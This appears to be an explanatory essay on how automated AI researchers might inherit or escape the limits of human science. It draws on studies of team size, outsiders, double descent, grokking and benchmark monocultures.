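Growth in research has also meant larger teams. In a 2019 paper, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans compared small and large teams using citations to 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. According to the summary in *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), teams of three or fewer more often introduced disruptive ideas, while large teams more often developed existing ones. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, while large teams drew on recent and prominent work. The two also depended on each other, since large teams often developed what small ones had discovered.

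Critics have since reached the opposite conclusion using oneD in place of the disruption index. They say oneD does not depend on how many references a paper has. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply that oneD wrongly counts some developmental work as disruptive, and report that large teams still produce more strongly developmental work after accounting for the number of references. Wu also co-wrote the original study, so the reply is not an independent check.

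Even if the pattern is real, team size may not cause it, because the type of project may determine how many people work on it. Nobody can build a particle detector with three people, and few funders would assemble 300 to explore a speculative idea. In that case, splitting a large team into small ones wouldn't change its projects. The result is weak evidence that an operator should divide automated researchers into small groups, though this would be easy to try.

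AI tools give a more direct indication of what machine labour might do. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations.

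To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed every paper in an abstract space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured how widely each batch spread. The papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than the others. Their range was narrower in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 smaller fields. The amount of available data explained where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity and funding explained little.

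Hao and colleagues say that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics science studies by 4.63 per cent, but their comparison does not support so strong a claim. AI papers were only 0.75 per cent of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by that much. Scientists may also have chosen AI because they already worked on topics with plenty of data. Most of the tools were statistical methods, such as programs for sorting images, that people applied to their own questions, so the study provides little evidence about systems that choose the questions themselves.

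The teams that used AI were also smaller, by 1.33 people on average, mainly because they had fewer junior scientists. If small teams were disruptive simply because of their size, one might have expected these teams to range more widely. The shortage of junior scientists may matter more than the smaller team size.

### Outsiders

Kuhn explained his remark about inventors who are very young or very new to a field by saying that such people have had less practice following the field's rules. The remark combines a claim about youth with a claim about newness, and the evidence for the two differs.

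In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens when an eminent scientist dies. They took their title from Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. They identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and the 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had recently worked. They compared these fields with about 31,000 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

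After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The increase was largest among the most cited papers. The number in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no earlier work in the field.

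Azoulay and colleagues found that these newcomers included established scientists from other fields. This supports the part of Kuhn's remark about being new to a field, but not the part about age. Azoulay and colleagues also report that earlier studies had found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept a paradigm shift.

The newcomers worked on the field's central problems but drew on research from outside it, and mostly did not build on the star's papers. Yet their work did not score as especially disruptive. Azoulay and colleagues describe it as many small revolutions, in which new ideas emerged without necessarily replacing old ones. They also chose the life sciences as an example of normal science, because molecular biology has kept the same basic framework for decades. Outsiders therefore improved normal science in these fields, but the study does not show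 that they would have replaced a framework.

Azoulay and colleagues infer that the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to keep outsiders away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that award federal grants and only three had edited journals, so they did not seem to be blocking outsiders directly. Outside work rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a star with more citations than the median. It rose by about 4 per cent after the deaths of the others, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Outsiders also seemed to enter less readily where the remaining researchers shared a narrow set of methods or worked closely together.

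In 2023 Feng Shi and James Evans looked for the sources of surprising research in tens of millions of papers and patents. They built a model that predicts which topics researchers will combine and which journals they will cite together, and called a paper surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. Surprising papers were more likely to be among the most cited. The surprising papers came most often from scientists who took a solution from their own field to readers in a distant one, rather than from teams with several specialities.

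Both studies count the outsiders who published but leave out those who tried and failed. Someone who enters a distant field may be more likely both to write an important paper and to waste several years. That is a serious risk for a human career, but a method that usually fails and occasionally succeeds brilliantly may be worthwhile for a large workforce.

### From human to machine labour

Automated researchers would escape some of these limits. A person who reads one paper a day covers less than half a per cent of a field that publishes 100,000 a year, while an AI system could read all of them. But if a thousand times as many researchers each wrote as much as before and read everything the others wrote, total reading would grow a millionfold, so they would have to be selective too. If they chose by citations, or relied on a language model that had learned mostly from discussions of famous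 work, they would reproduce the canon that Chu and Evans describe. People who still had to approve the results would have even more papers to deal with than they do now.

Competition between new ideas depends on how fast they arrive compared with how fast researchers can examine them, so it could get worse. However, an operator could hold new proposals back and compare them in batches, which no human field can easily arrange.

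Another possible cause of the slowdown is the time it takes to learn a science. In *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, an early version of their study, Park, Leahey and Funk (2021) mention the theory that scientists need ever more training to reach the frontier of their field, which leaves them less time to advance it. Copying a trained AI system avoids most of that training time, but it would not help if the remaining ideas are harder to find or need larger experiments.

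Careers are also less of an obstacle for automated researchers. One that enters a famous scientist's field has no reputation or grant to lose, only computing time. But it could still pick up the bad habits of human careers from the way developers reward it. If they reward it for getting papers accepted, it has an incentive to split its results across many papers and cite influential researchers.

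It is less clear whether an AI system would count as an outsider. It can bring in methods from distant fields, as the newcomers in Azoulay and colleagues' study did. But it has also learned the rules of the field it enters as thoroughly as any student there, and Kuhn thought newcomers had an advantage because they hadn't practised those rules. A developer could test this by leaving a field's literature out of the training data and giving the model only the field's measurements and unsolved problems.

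The tendency to study topics with plentiful data may be the hardest of these limits to overcome. Human scientists used AI on such topics, and automated researchers that work mainly on computers will have even more reason to choose them. Extra labour would then go mostly to questions that existing instruments and records can already answer, unless someone pays for new measurements.

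## Double descent and grokking

Neural networks offer a good test of Kuhn's account of anomalies, because experiments on small ones take few resources and textbooks contained clear predictions about them. Since 2016, researchers have drawn attention to several results that contradict those predictions. Networks can fit randomly assigned labels. Their error on new data can rise and then fall again as they get larger (double descent). A network's accuracy on new examples can also rise suddenly, long after it has memorised its training examples (grokking).

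### The bias-variance trade-off

The textbook predictions concern generalisation, meaning how well a model does on examples it has not seen. Suppose a statistician fits a curve to twenty noisy measurements. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data. A polynomial of degree 19 can pass through all twenty points, but it also follows the noise, and twenty fresh measurements would give a very different curve. Averaged over many possible sets of measurements, the squared error on a new point is

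bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the distance between the average fitted curve and the true one. Variance measures how widely the fitted curves scatter around their average, and noise is the part of the error that no model can remove. Extra parameters (adjustable numbers such as a network's weights) usually lower the bias and raise the variance. As a model grows, its error on new data should therefore fall and then rise, in a U shape.

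Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, on the right-hand end of the U. The textbook says that a model with no training error "is overfit to the training data and will typically generalize poorly". The usual remedies were a smaller model or regularisation, which is any technique that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. Examples include penalising large weights and early stopping, which ends training when results on held-out data no longer improve.

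Learning theorists made the idea precise by measuring a model's capacity, the richness of the set of functions it can represent. One measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the model can fit labels chosen by coin toss. If it fits them badly, its success on real training data is unlikely to be a fluke, and theorists can put a limit on the gap between training error and test error. For a model that can fit anything, this calculation gives no useful limit.

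### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this reasoning on ordinary image-recognition networks. They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced every label with one drawn at random, so that a picture of a cat might count as a truck. Then they trained the networks with the same settings as before. With all regularisation turned off, the accuracies were:

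| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 100% | 86% | 100% | 10% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 100% | 76% | 99.8% | 10% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 100% | 52% | 100% | 10% |

The networks memorised nearly all of the random labels, and took only a little longer than they did to learn the true ones. They learned nothing general from the random labels, because they did no better on new images than guessing, which would score 10 per cent. On a larger collection with a thousand categories, a network memorised 95 per cent of about a million random labels. Other networks fitted images made of pure noise.

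The experiment is damaging because it used the same network, pictures and training procedure with both true and random labels. For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A limit calculated from the network's capacity alone has to cover both cases, so it can't be lower than 90 points and can't explain why the gap was only 14 with true labels. Regularisation doesn't explain it either, since turning it off lowered that network's test accuracy by only about three points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that, on the classical account, these networks would have failed to fit the random labels if they could represent only simple functions.

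### The second descent

Belkin and colleagues kept the U-shaped curve as the left half of a longer one. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The first layer was random and fixed, so only the second layer learned. They varied the number of features the first layer supplied. As the number rose to 10,000, one for each image, test error traced a U. At that point, which they call the interpolation threshold, the model could fit every training image exactly but did no better than guessing on new ones. With more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U.

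Their explanation is that a model at the threshold has essentially one way to fit the data, however contorted. A larger model has many ways to fit the same data, and the training method selects one with small weights, which tends to be smoother. When they fitted ten points on a graph using 40 features, the overall size of the weights, suitably scaled, was about 695, compared with about 159 using 4,000 features. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the error), passes through all the points and still stays close to the true curve.

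Belkin and colleagues found the same curve for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but the evidence there is weaker. They first made a single tree larger until it fitted the data, then added more trees. The second descent therefore begins exactly where the horizontal axis switches from the size of one tree to the number of trees.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep Double Descent* that double descent occurs in modern networks and can also occur during a single training run. They define a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. Error peaks when this number is close to the number of training examples available. Longer training raises effective complexity, so a large network can pass through the peak as it trains. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, the peak appears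 when researchers use neither early stopping nor regularisation, and neither "too large is worse" nor "bigger is better" always holds.

### An exact formula

Mathematicians can calculate the whole curve for linear regression, and Hastie, Montanari and colleagues did so for several cases in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). Trevor Hastie had also co-written the textbook with the warning about zero training error.

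The simplest case has n samples, and each outcome is a weighted sum of p features plus noise of variance σ². The features are isotropic, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable. Let r² be the sum of the squares of the true weights, which measures the strength of the signal, and let γ = p/n be the number of parameters per sample. When γ is above 1, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the method chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the same solution. For large n and p, the excess risk (the average squared error on new data, not counting the noise) is

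- σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1,
- r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1.

Below the threshold, the formula contains only variance, which grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Above it, the first term is bias. The data fix only n of the p directions in which the weights could vary, so the fit misses a share 1 − 1/γ of the signal. The second term is variance, which shrinks as γ grows because the method can spread the effect of the noise over more small weights.

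The table below uses σ² = 1 and r² = 5. For illustration, its last column assumes that the model lacks some relevant features and that their share of the signal is (1 + γ)^(−1.5), so a larger model misses less of the signal. The missing signal adds to the error directly and also acts as extra noise.

| Parameters per sample (γ) | Excess risk, model has every relevant feature | Excess risk, model lacks some |
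|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 28 |
| 1.1 | 10.5 | 28 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

In the simplest case the error falls a second time, but not as low as it was before the peak. The second minimum is an excess risk of about 3.5, near γ = 1.8, while a model with half as many parameters as samples has an excess risk of 1. A model that ignored the data and always predicted zero would score 5, so 3.5 is only a modest improvement. The formula therefore explains the peak but not why very large networks do so well.

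Hastie and colleagues show that the second valley can be lower when the model leaves out part of the truth, as in the last column. Extra features then reduce the bias, and the lowest error can lie beyond the threshold. The second valley can also be lower when the features reflect a few hidden variables, as the thousands of pixels in a photograph of a face depend on the angle of the head and the lighting. Each extra feature then gives more information about those variables, and the error can keep falling however many features there are. They also found that with isotropic features, a well-chosen penalty on large weights beats the unpenalised method at every value of γ.

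More data can also make a model worse. In the simplest case, a model with 110 parameters has an excess risk of 3.5 when trained on 55 samples (γ = 2). With 100 samples (γ = 1.1), the risk triples to 10.5, and with 220 samples it drops to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues found that extra data can hurt neural networks too.

### Sightings since 1989

Belkin and colleagues included a passage on the "historical absence" of double descent, and suggested why researchers might have overlooked it. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, replied that several had not:

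- In 1989 F. Vallet and colleagues showed the effect in experiments on artificial data. They varied the number of samples rather than the number of parameters.
- In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues gave the first theoretical results, using methods from physics.
- In 1998 Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin took a classifier at the peak and improved it simply by adding random features.
- In 2000 Duin published curves from real data that look much like the ones Belkin and colleagues drew.

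Other papers mention more cases. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) lists Opper's work from 1995 and 2001 and several neural network studies from 2017 and 2018. Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds a 1991 paper that Yann LeCun co-wrote.

Loog and colleagues agree that Belkin and colleagues went well beyond these findings, which mostly concerned one kind of linear method. But the peak had been in print for almost thirty years before it became famous. Merton would have recognised the pattern of repeated discovery and neglect. Vallet and colleagues also showed in 1989 that regularisation helps, which gave researchers a practical reason to treat the peak as a defect to avoid rather than evidence against the usual theory.

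### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used very small datasets that a program can generate, such as tables of modular arithmetic. Addition modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 90 + 10 = 3. The researchers trained a small transformer on some of the equations in a table and tested it on the rest. The transformer received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 4 comes after 3.

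The best-known example in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" is a network trained on half of the equations for division modulo 97. It answered those equations almost perfectly within a thousand steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to guessing until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect after roughly a million. With smaller training sets, the network took longer to generalise. Anyone following the usual advice to stop training early would have concluded that the network had only memorised its answers.

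Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and took its calculation apart. The network had placed each number a on a circle by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combined two numbers with a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

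and the matching rule for the sine. Finally, it gave each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998 against 1, too close to be safe. The network used five values of k and added up the scores, so that the right answer stood out clearly.

They also measured how this circuit (a mechanism inside the network) grew during training. It developed steadily through the long period when test accuracy was flat. Accuracy jumped when weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers that had been getting in the way.

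### Many explanations

In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark traced grokking to the overall size of a network's weights. Many sizes allow a good fit to the training data, but only a narrow range gives good results on new data. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from the arithmetic tasks where it first appeared. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui found grokking in other models, including linear regression, and induced it by adding irrelevant inputs. They suggest that it may occur in any model whose training is a search guided by both error and complexity.

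These accounts fit together fairly well. A network first finds a complicated solution because it is easy to reach, and regularisation then slowly moves it to a simpler one. But researchers have kept proposing other explanations. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) cites separate papers that treat grokking as compression, as a matter of circuit geometry, as an "entanglement transition" borrowed from physics and as a product of numerical instability. Work on double descent also continues. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) approaches it through data compression, and *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies it in networks that generate images.

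In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) think much of this effort is inefficient. They count 389 papers at three leading conferences in 2024 that mention double descent, grokking or the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task just as well by itself. Yet they find little sign of these effects in practical applications. Double descent generally does not appear when developers compare language models of different sizes. Researchers have mostly produced grokking on small arithmetic tasks or by starting a network with unusually large weights. Attempts to observe its standard form in realistic settings have failed.

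Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that explaining an effect such as double descent or grokking by itself "may be no more useful than solving a puzzle". They mean this as a criticism, but Kuhn thought a science makes progress by solving puzzles. They value the effects as tests of broader theories. Double descent led researchers to re-examine memorisation and the bias-variance trade-off. Work on grokking exposed a numerical fault in a standard part of neural networks and led to a more stable version. Normal science could have absorbed all of these useful gains.

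### Wilson's argument

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, goes further and denies that most of these results were anomalies. Zhang and colleagues had called for rethinking generalisation, and *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), a thesis, is subtitled *Textbooks Need an Update*. Wilson replies that the textbooks would not need rewriting if their authors had paid attention to decades-old results.

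Wilson first reproduces the effects in well-understood models. One is a polynomial of degree 150 whose coefficients are penalised more heavily the higher the power of x. It can fit pure noise exactly, but when the data lie near a straight line, it fits something close to a line, because that keeps the penalty low. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, a preference for simple solutions that doesn't rule out complex ones. In his view, it was a mistake to think that a model must be unable to fit noise in order to generalise. He also points to a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, which fits the photographs perfectly even when some of their labels have been altered, and still does reasonably well on new photographs.

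He then turns to theory. Suppose that before seeing any data, a theorist gives each possible trained model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. For an error rate between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, the following holds for all the models at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. If the theorist gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions, a model that compresses to C bits has a weight P(h) of about 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C. A large network can therefore have a strong guarantee if it compresses well.

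With 50,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, a network that has no training error and compresses to 2,000 bits has a test error of at most about 12 per cent. In the random-label experiment, a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten categories must store them, which takes about 166,000 bits. The bound is then above 100 per cent, so it correctly guarantees nothing. Rademacher complexity gives the same useless answer in both cases. The basic version of the compression bound dates from 1984, and a more powerful relative, PAC-Bayes, from the late 1990s.

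If Wilson is right, double descent resembles the problem of the Moon's perigee, where the accepted law was correct but mathematicians had applied it badly. He makes a strong case for the narrow claim that these effects do not contradict all earlier theory and are not peculiar to neural networks. However, the old inequality implies only that a network will generalise if it fits the data and compresses well. Nobody could have deduced from it that training would produce such networks. Researchers first obtained useful guarantees of this kind for neural networks in 2017, after Zhang and colleagues had posed the problem. A 2022 bound limits the error on the same collection of photographs to 16.6 per cent for a network with millions of weights.

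Wilson partly explains why training produces simple solutions. As a network grows, solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights make up a larger share of those that fit the data, and such solutions also tend to be simpler. Other researchers picked weights at random until some fit the data, and the resulting networks were competitive with normally trained ones. But Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased toward simple solutions, and he acknowledges that much else about them is poorly understood, such as how they learn useful representations of their data.

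### A change of questions

Theorists did change what they asked. Before 2016, much of their work concerned the size of the set of functions a network can represent. They now ask more often which of the many functions that fit the data a network ends up with, and why. New theories are also now routinely held to the random-label test. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that a proposed measure cannot explain generalisation if it gives the same value for true and random labels. Wilson accepts this test and uses it to defend his own candidate.

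By the tests drawn from Kuhn, these are a new standard and a new model problem. There was also a small Kuhn loss, because researchers can use a limit based on capacity to calculate before training how many examples will be enough, but can calculate one based on compression only after they have a trained network to compress. But the old theory remains correct for small models, and the U-shaped curve is part of the longer one. The field also did not need a new generation of researchers to accept the new curve, since one of the textbook's own authors helped work it out.

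The discovery of double descent had little practical importance for the engineers who built neural networks. As Belkin and colleagues point out, they already chose networks large enough to fit their training data easily. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had about 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million images. Developers of language models now avoid the peak in error altogether. Many of their models have fewer parameters than training examples, and they usually choose sizes from scaling laws, which summarise how error falls as models and data grow. The peak also appears only when training omits regularisation and early stopping, so it has very little effect on their work.

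The results were therefore anomalous for one community but not for its neighbour, just as X-rays were an anomaly for physicists who worked with cathode rays but not for astronomers. Kuhn expected a crisis to stop researchers from trusting the paradigm in their daily work. Here the people whose theory failed mostly didn't rely on it to build anything, so it could fail without interrupting their work. Theorists also had several partial explanations within a few years and could resolve anomalies about as fast as they exposed them, which keeps the number of unresolved anomalies level in the simple model of a crisis.

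### Whether large sweeps would have found them

The people who found these effects were often newcomers of some kind. Some of the earliest observations of double descent came from research that applied methods from physics to learning. Chiyuan Zhang did the random-label experiments as an intern at Google Brain, though with well-established co-authors. Burda and Edwards told MIT Technology Review that they found grokking by accident, when they left some experiments running for days instead of hours.

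A large automated workforce might not have found these effects quickly, even though none of this work needed much computing power. Laboratories already run sweeps, in which they train many networks with different settings and keep whichever does best on held-out data. Running a thousand times as many sweeps would still have been a poor way to find these effects, because the people who design them look for good results and limit spending on bad ones.

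Double descent is easy to miss because, as Belkin and colleagues note, the peak covers only a narrow range of model sizes. In one of their experiments, a network with a single hidden layer learned from 4,000 images of digits, and the threshold came at 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units. A sweep that tried 10, 200 and 1,000 units could miss the peak entirely. Early stopping and regularisation also flatten it. Researchers who work only with small models then see the textbook curve, while those who work only with large models see that bigger is better. Both find what they expected, like the people who took a black four of hearts for an ordinary card.

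Grokking appears only if a run continues for about a thousand times as long as the network takes to fit its training data. If every automated researcher stops when held-out results level off, none will see it, however many there are. Researchers that sometimes make mistakes are more likely to see it. If accidents like the one at OpenAI happened once in ten years, a thousand times as many experiments would produce one about every four days. Somebody would still have to notice that the result was strange and not attribute it to a bug, the usual cause of such results.

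An operator could make surprising results easier to notice by having each agent predict the outcome of a run before starting it, then having other agents repeat the runs with the worst predictions. That would have flagged both the peak in double descent and the late jump in grokking, if those runs had been done. It would not have shown that the peak was important. Duin's curves showed the peak clearly in 2000, but the methods that produced it were not winning any contests, and the remedy was already known. More sightings in the 1990s would probably have led to more advice about regularisation.

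The random-label experiment differs in that it was deliberate and no sweep contains it, since nobody who wants an accurate classifier trains it on false labels. Zhang and colleagues got the idea from the randomisation test, a routine statistical tool in which a researcher scrambles the data to see how much of a result survives. Automated researchers told to raise accuracy would have had no reason to try it, but they could have done it in an afternoon if told to run every standard statistical test on every popular network. They would have needed no new concept to see that the capacity measures had failed.

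## Young rivals and the incumbent's benchmarks

An operator who tells automated researchers to raise accuracy will mostly get improvements to the method that already scores best. This can deny a better framework a fair trial. A young framework makes mistakes that more work would remove, and researchers score it on problems they chose because the dominant framework (the incumbent) handles them well. It may also lack explanations that the incumbent provides, so adopting it looks like a step backwards.

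### What phlogiston explained

Lavoisier's chemistry had all these disadvantages in the 1770s. According to the phlogiston theory, a metal consisted of an earthy substance, its calx, combined with phlogiston, so heating the metal in air drove off the phlogiston and left the calx. The calxes of iron, copper and lead look like different kinds of earth, while the metals are all shiny and malleable. The theory explained this by saying that the metals all contained phlogiston, which the calxes lacked.

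Lavoisier reversed this, taking the metal to be the simple substance and the calx to be the metal combined with oxygen. His account explained why 100 grams of tin turn into about 127 grams of calx, a gain that phlogiston theorists found awkward. But it treated iron, copper and lead as separate elements with no common ingredient, so it could not explain why they are alike. Kuhn used this as an example of what is now called Kuhn loss. Physicists supplied a new explanation only from 1900 onwards, attributing the shared properties of metals to electrons that move freely through them.

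The new chemistry was also unfinished. Iron gives off flammable hydrogen when it dissolves in acid, but its calx does not. Phlogiston theorists could say that the gas was phlogiston escaping from the metal. Lavoisier had no good answer until 1783, when he concluded that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen and that the gas came from the water. A chemist in 1780 would have favoured Lavoisier if he judged the theories by weight measurements, but phlogiston if he judged them by how they explained the gas or the similarity of metals. More chemists might have found the composition of water sooner, but they could hardly have found the electron, which later helped explain why metals are alike.

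### Neural networks in the kernel years

Neural networks spent the late 1990s and early 2000s in the shadow of kernel methods, the best known of which is the support vector machine. It separates two classes of example with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If no straight line will do, a kernel function compares the examples as though each had extra features. When each example has two measurements, for instance,

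(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²,

so squaring an ordinary comparison of the examples x and z brings in the squares and products of their measurements. A straight boundary among those features can be an ellipse among the original measurements.

Training a support vector machine always finds the best boundary, because the problem has no inferior solutions to get stuck in. The boundary depends on only some of the examples, called support vectors, so removing any other example and retraining doesn't move it. If 300 of 10,000 examples are support vectors, a researcher who held out each example in turn would see at most 300 errors, or 3 per cent.

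Neural networks came with no such assurances. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research, explains that training could settle on a poor solution, good results took guesswork and repeated attempts, and ordinary processors were slow. Yet the networks could be just as accurate. On MNIST, a benchmark with 60,000 handwritten digits for training, the best support vector machine of 2002 misread 0.56 per cent of the test digits, and a convolutional network misread 0.4 per cent the next year.

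A benchmark that small could not reveal the networks' main advantage. A standard kernel method compares every pair of training examples, or 3.6 billion comparisons for 60,000 digits and 1.4 trillion for the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet contest. A network processes a few images at a time, so twenty times as many images require only about twenty times as much computation per pass through the data.

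When researchers switched to deep learning, they gave up the certainty of finding the best solution, and they gave up features that people could interpret. A decision tree is a list of questions that anyone can read, and earlier vision programs used measurements designed by people, such as the direction of the edges in each part of a picture. But nobody could say what most of the features in a large network meant. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award for earlier work on kernel methods, compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied that sticking to methods because there is a theory for them is like looking for lost car keys under a street light.

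This Kuhn loss is milder than the chemists', because an engineer can still use a support vector machine where a guarantee matters. But the same trade has spread to other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that deep learning and AI have grown faster than scientific output as a whole since 2015, while linear and logistic regression have stagnated or lagged behind. Regression estimates the effect of each factor, which a deep network does not, and it remains well established in medicine.

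### How benchmarks helped and then narrowed the field

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers from leading AI conferences. In their account, benchmarks at first helped outsiders. The American defence research agency DARPA had given a few symbolic AI groups millions of dollars a year with hardly any conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and one way they assessed a project was by how nervous the speaker looked. After the field failed to deliver on its promises, a manager named Allen Sears proposed a competition in 1985. Teams would run their programs on data they had not seen, the most accurate would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods.

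The first contest, in 1987, set a speech recognition program of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical method called a hidden Markov model, from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The model won narrowly, then decisively the next year against a larger field. The benchmark established a neglected rival after decades of argument had failed to, probably because the funder, not the incumbent, had chosen the test.

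For the next twenty years, accuracy was the main measure but not the only one. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could also stand out by learning a lot from little data. Reviewers also cared about theory. Then AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Koch and Peterson call its design nearly identical to LeNet, a network from 1989, but its developers used graphics chips to train a far larger version. Other methods could not use those chips or large datasets nearly as well.

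After that, tables of accuracy largely replaced learning curves. If researchers need a record score to publish, their safest choice is to start from the current record holder and change it slightly. Companies had a similar reason to keep scaling up. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks reward the accuracy at which large networks excel, and the networks' opacity makes them harder to judge in any other way.

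Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. Their data show that after 2013, publications on deep learning soared while those on other methods stayed roughly level, so the other methods' share of the field fell steeply. But the same would happen in a field that had found a better method, and the data cannot show whether another method would have done as well with equal effort. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats the rise of deep learning as a triumph for benchmarks. Koch and Peterson concede that the monoculture may be bringing the field closer to its original goal of general AI.

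### Which tasks count

A benchmark also favours some methods through its choice of tasks. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, re-ranked about 55 language models using only some of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. On another benchmark, the Long Range Arena, the model with the best average did not come first on any of the five tasks they examined. Averaging favours all-rounders, which puts a young method at a disadvantage if it is excellent at one task and poor at the rest.

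Dehghani and colleagues' clearest case of a built-in advantage is GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Seven of its nine tasks require a model to compare two pieces of text, for example to decide whether one follows from the other. Transformers are good at this because they can relate any word in one text to any word in the other. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally plausible tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop convolutional networks for language instead.

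Latecomers face a further handicap. Researchers who have worked on a benchmark for years share tricks for it, such as training a model on one of its tasks before another. These tricks may not work on a new kind of model. Reviewers then compare a first attempt with a method that hundreds of people have tuned.

These rankings changed mainly because many of the models had similar scores, and most were variants of the transformer. No choice of images would have reversed AlexNet's lead of more than ten percentage points. The choice of tasks can therefore change the ranking of frameworks that perform about equally well, but for a young framework that is far behind, its lack of development time probably matters more.

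### A rival to the transformer

State-space models, of which Mamba (2023) is the best known, are a live example. A transformer compares each word of a text with all the earlier ones, so a text a hundred times longer needs about ten thousand times as many comparisons. A state-space model keeps a memory h of fixed size and updates it with each new word x:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ.

The matrices A and B control how much the model forgets and how much it takes in. The model's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but its fixed-size memory cannot hold every detail of a long document.

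S4, an ancestor of Mamba, became known in 2021 as the first model to solve the hardest task in the Long Range Arena benchmark, which involved tracing a path through a picture presented as a string of 16,384 pixels. It trailed the transformer on ordinary language, so which design looked better depended on the benchmark used to compare them.

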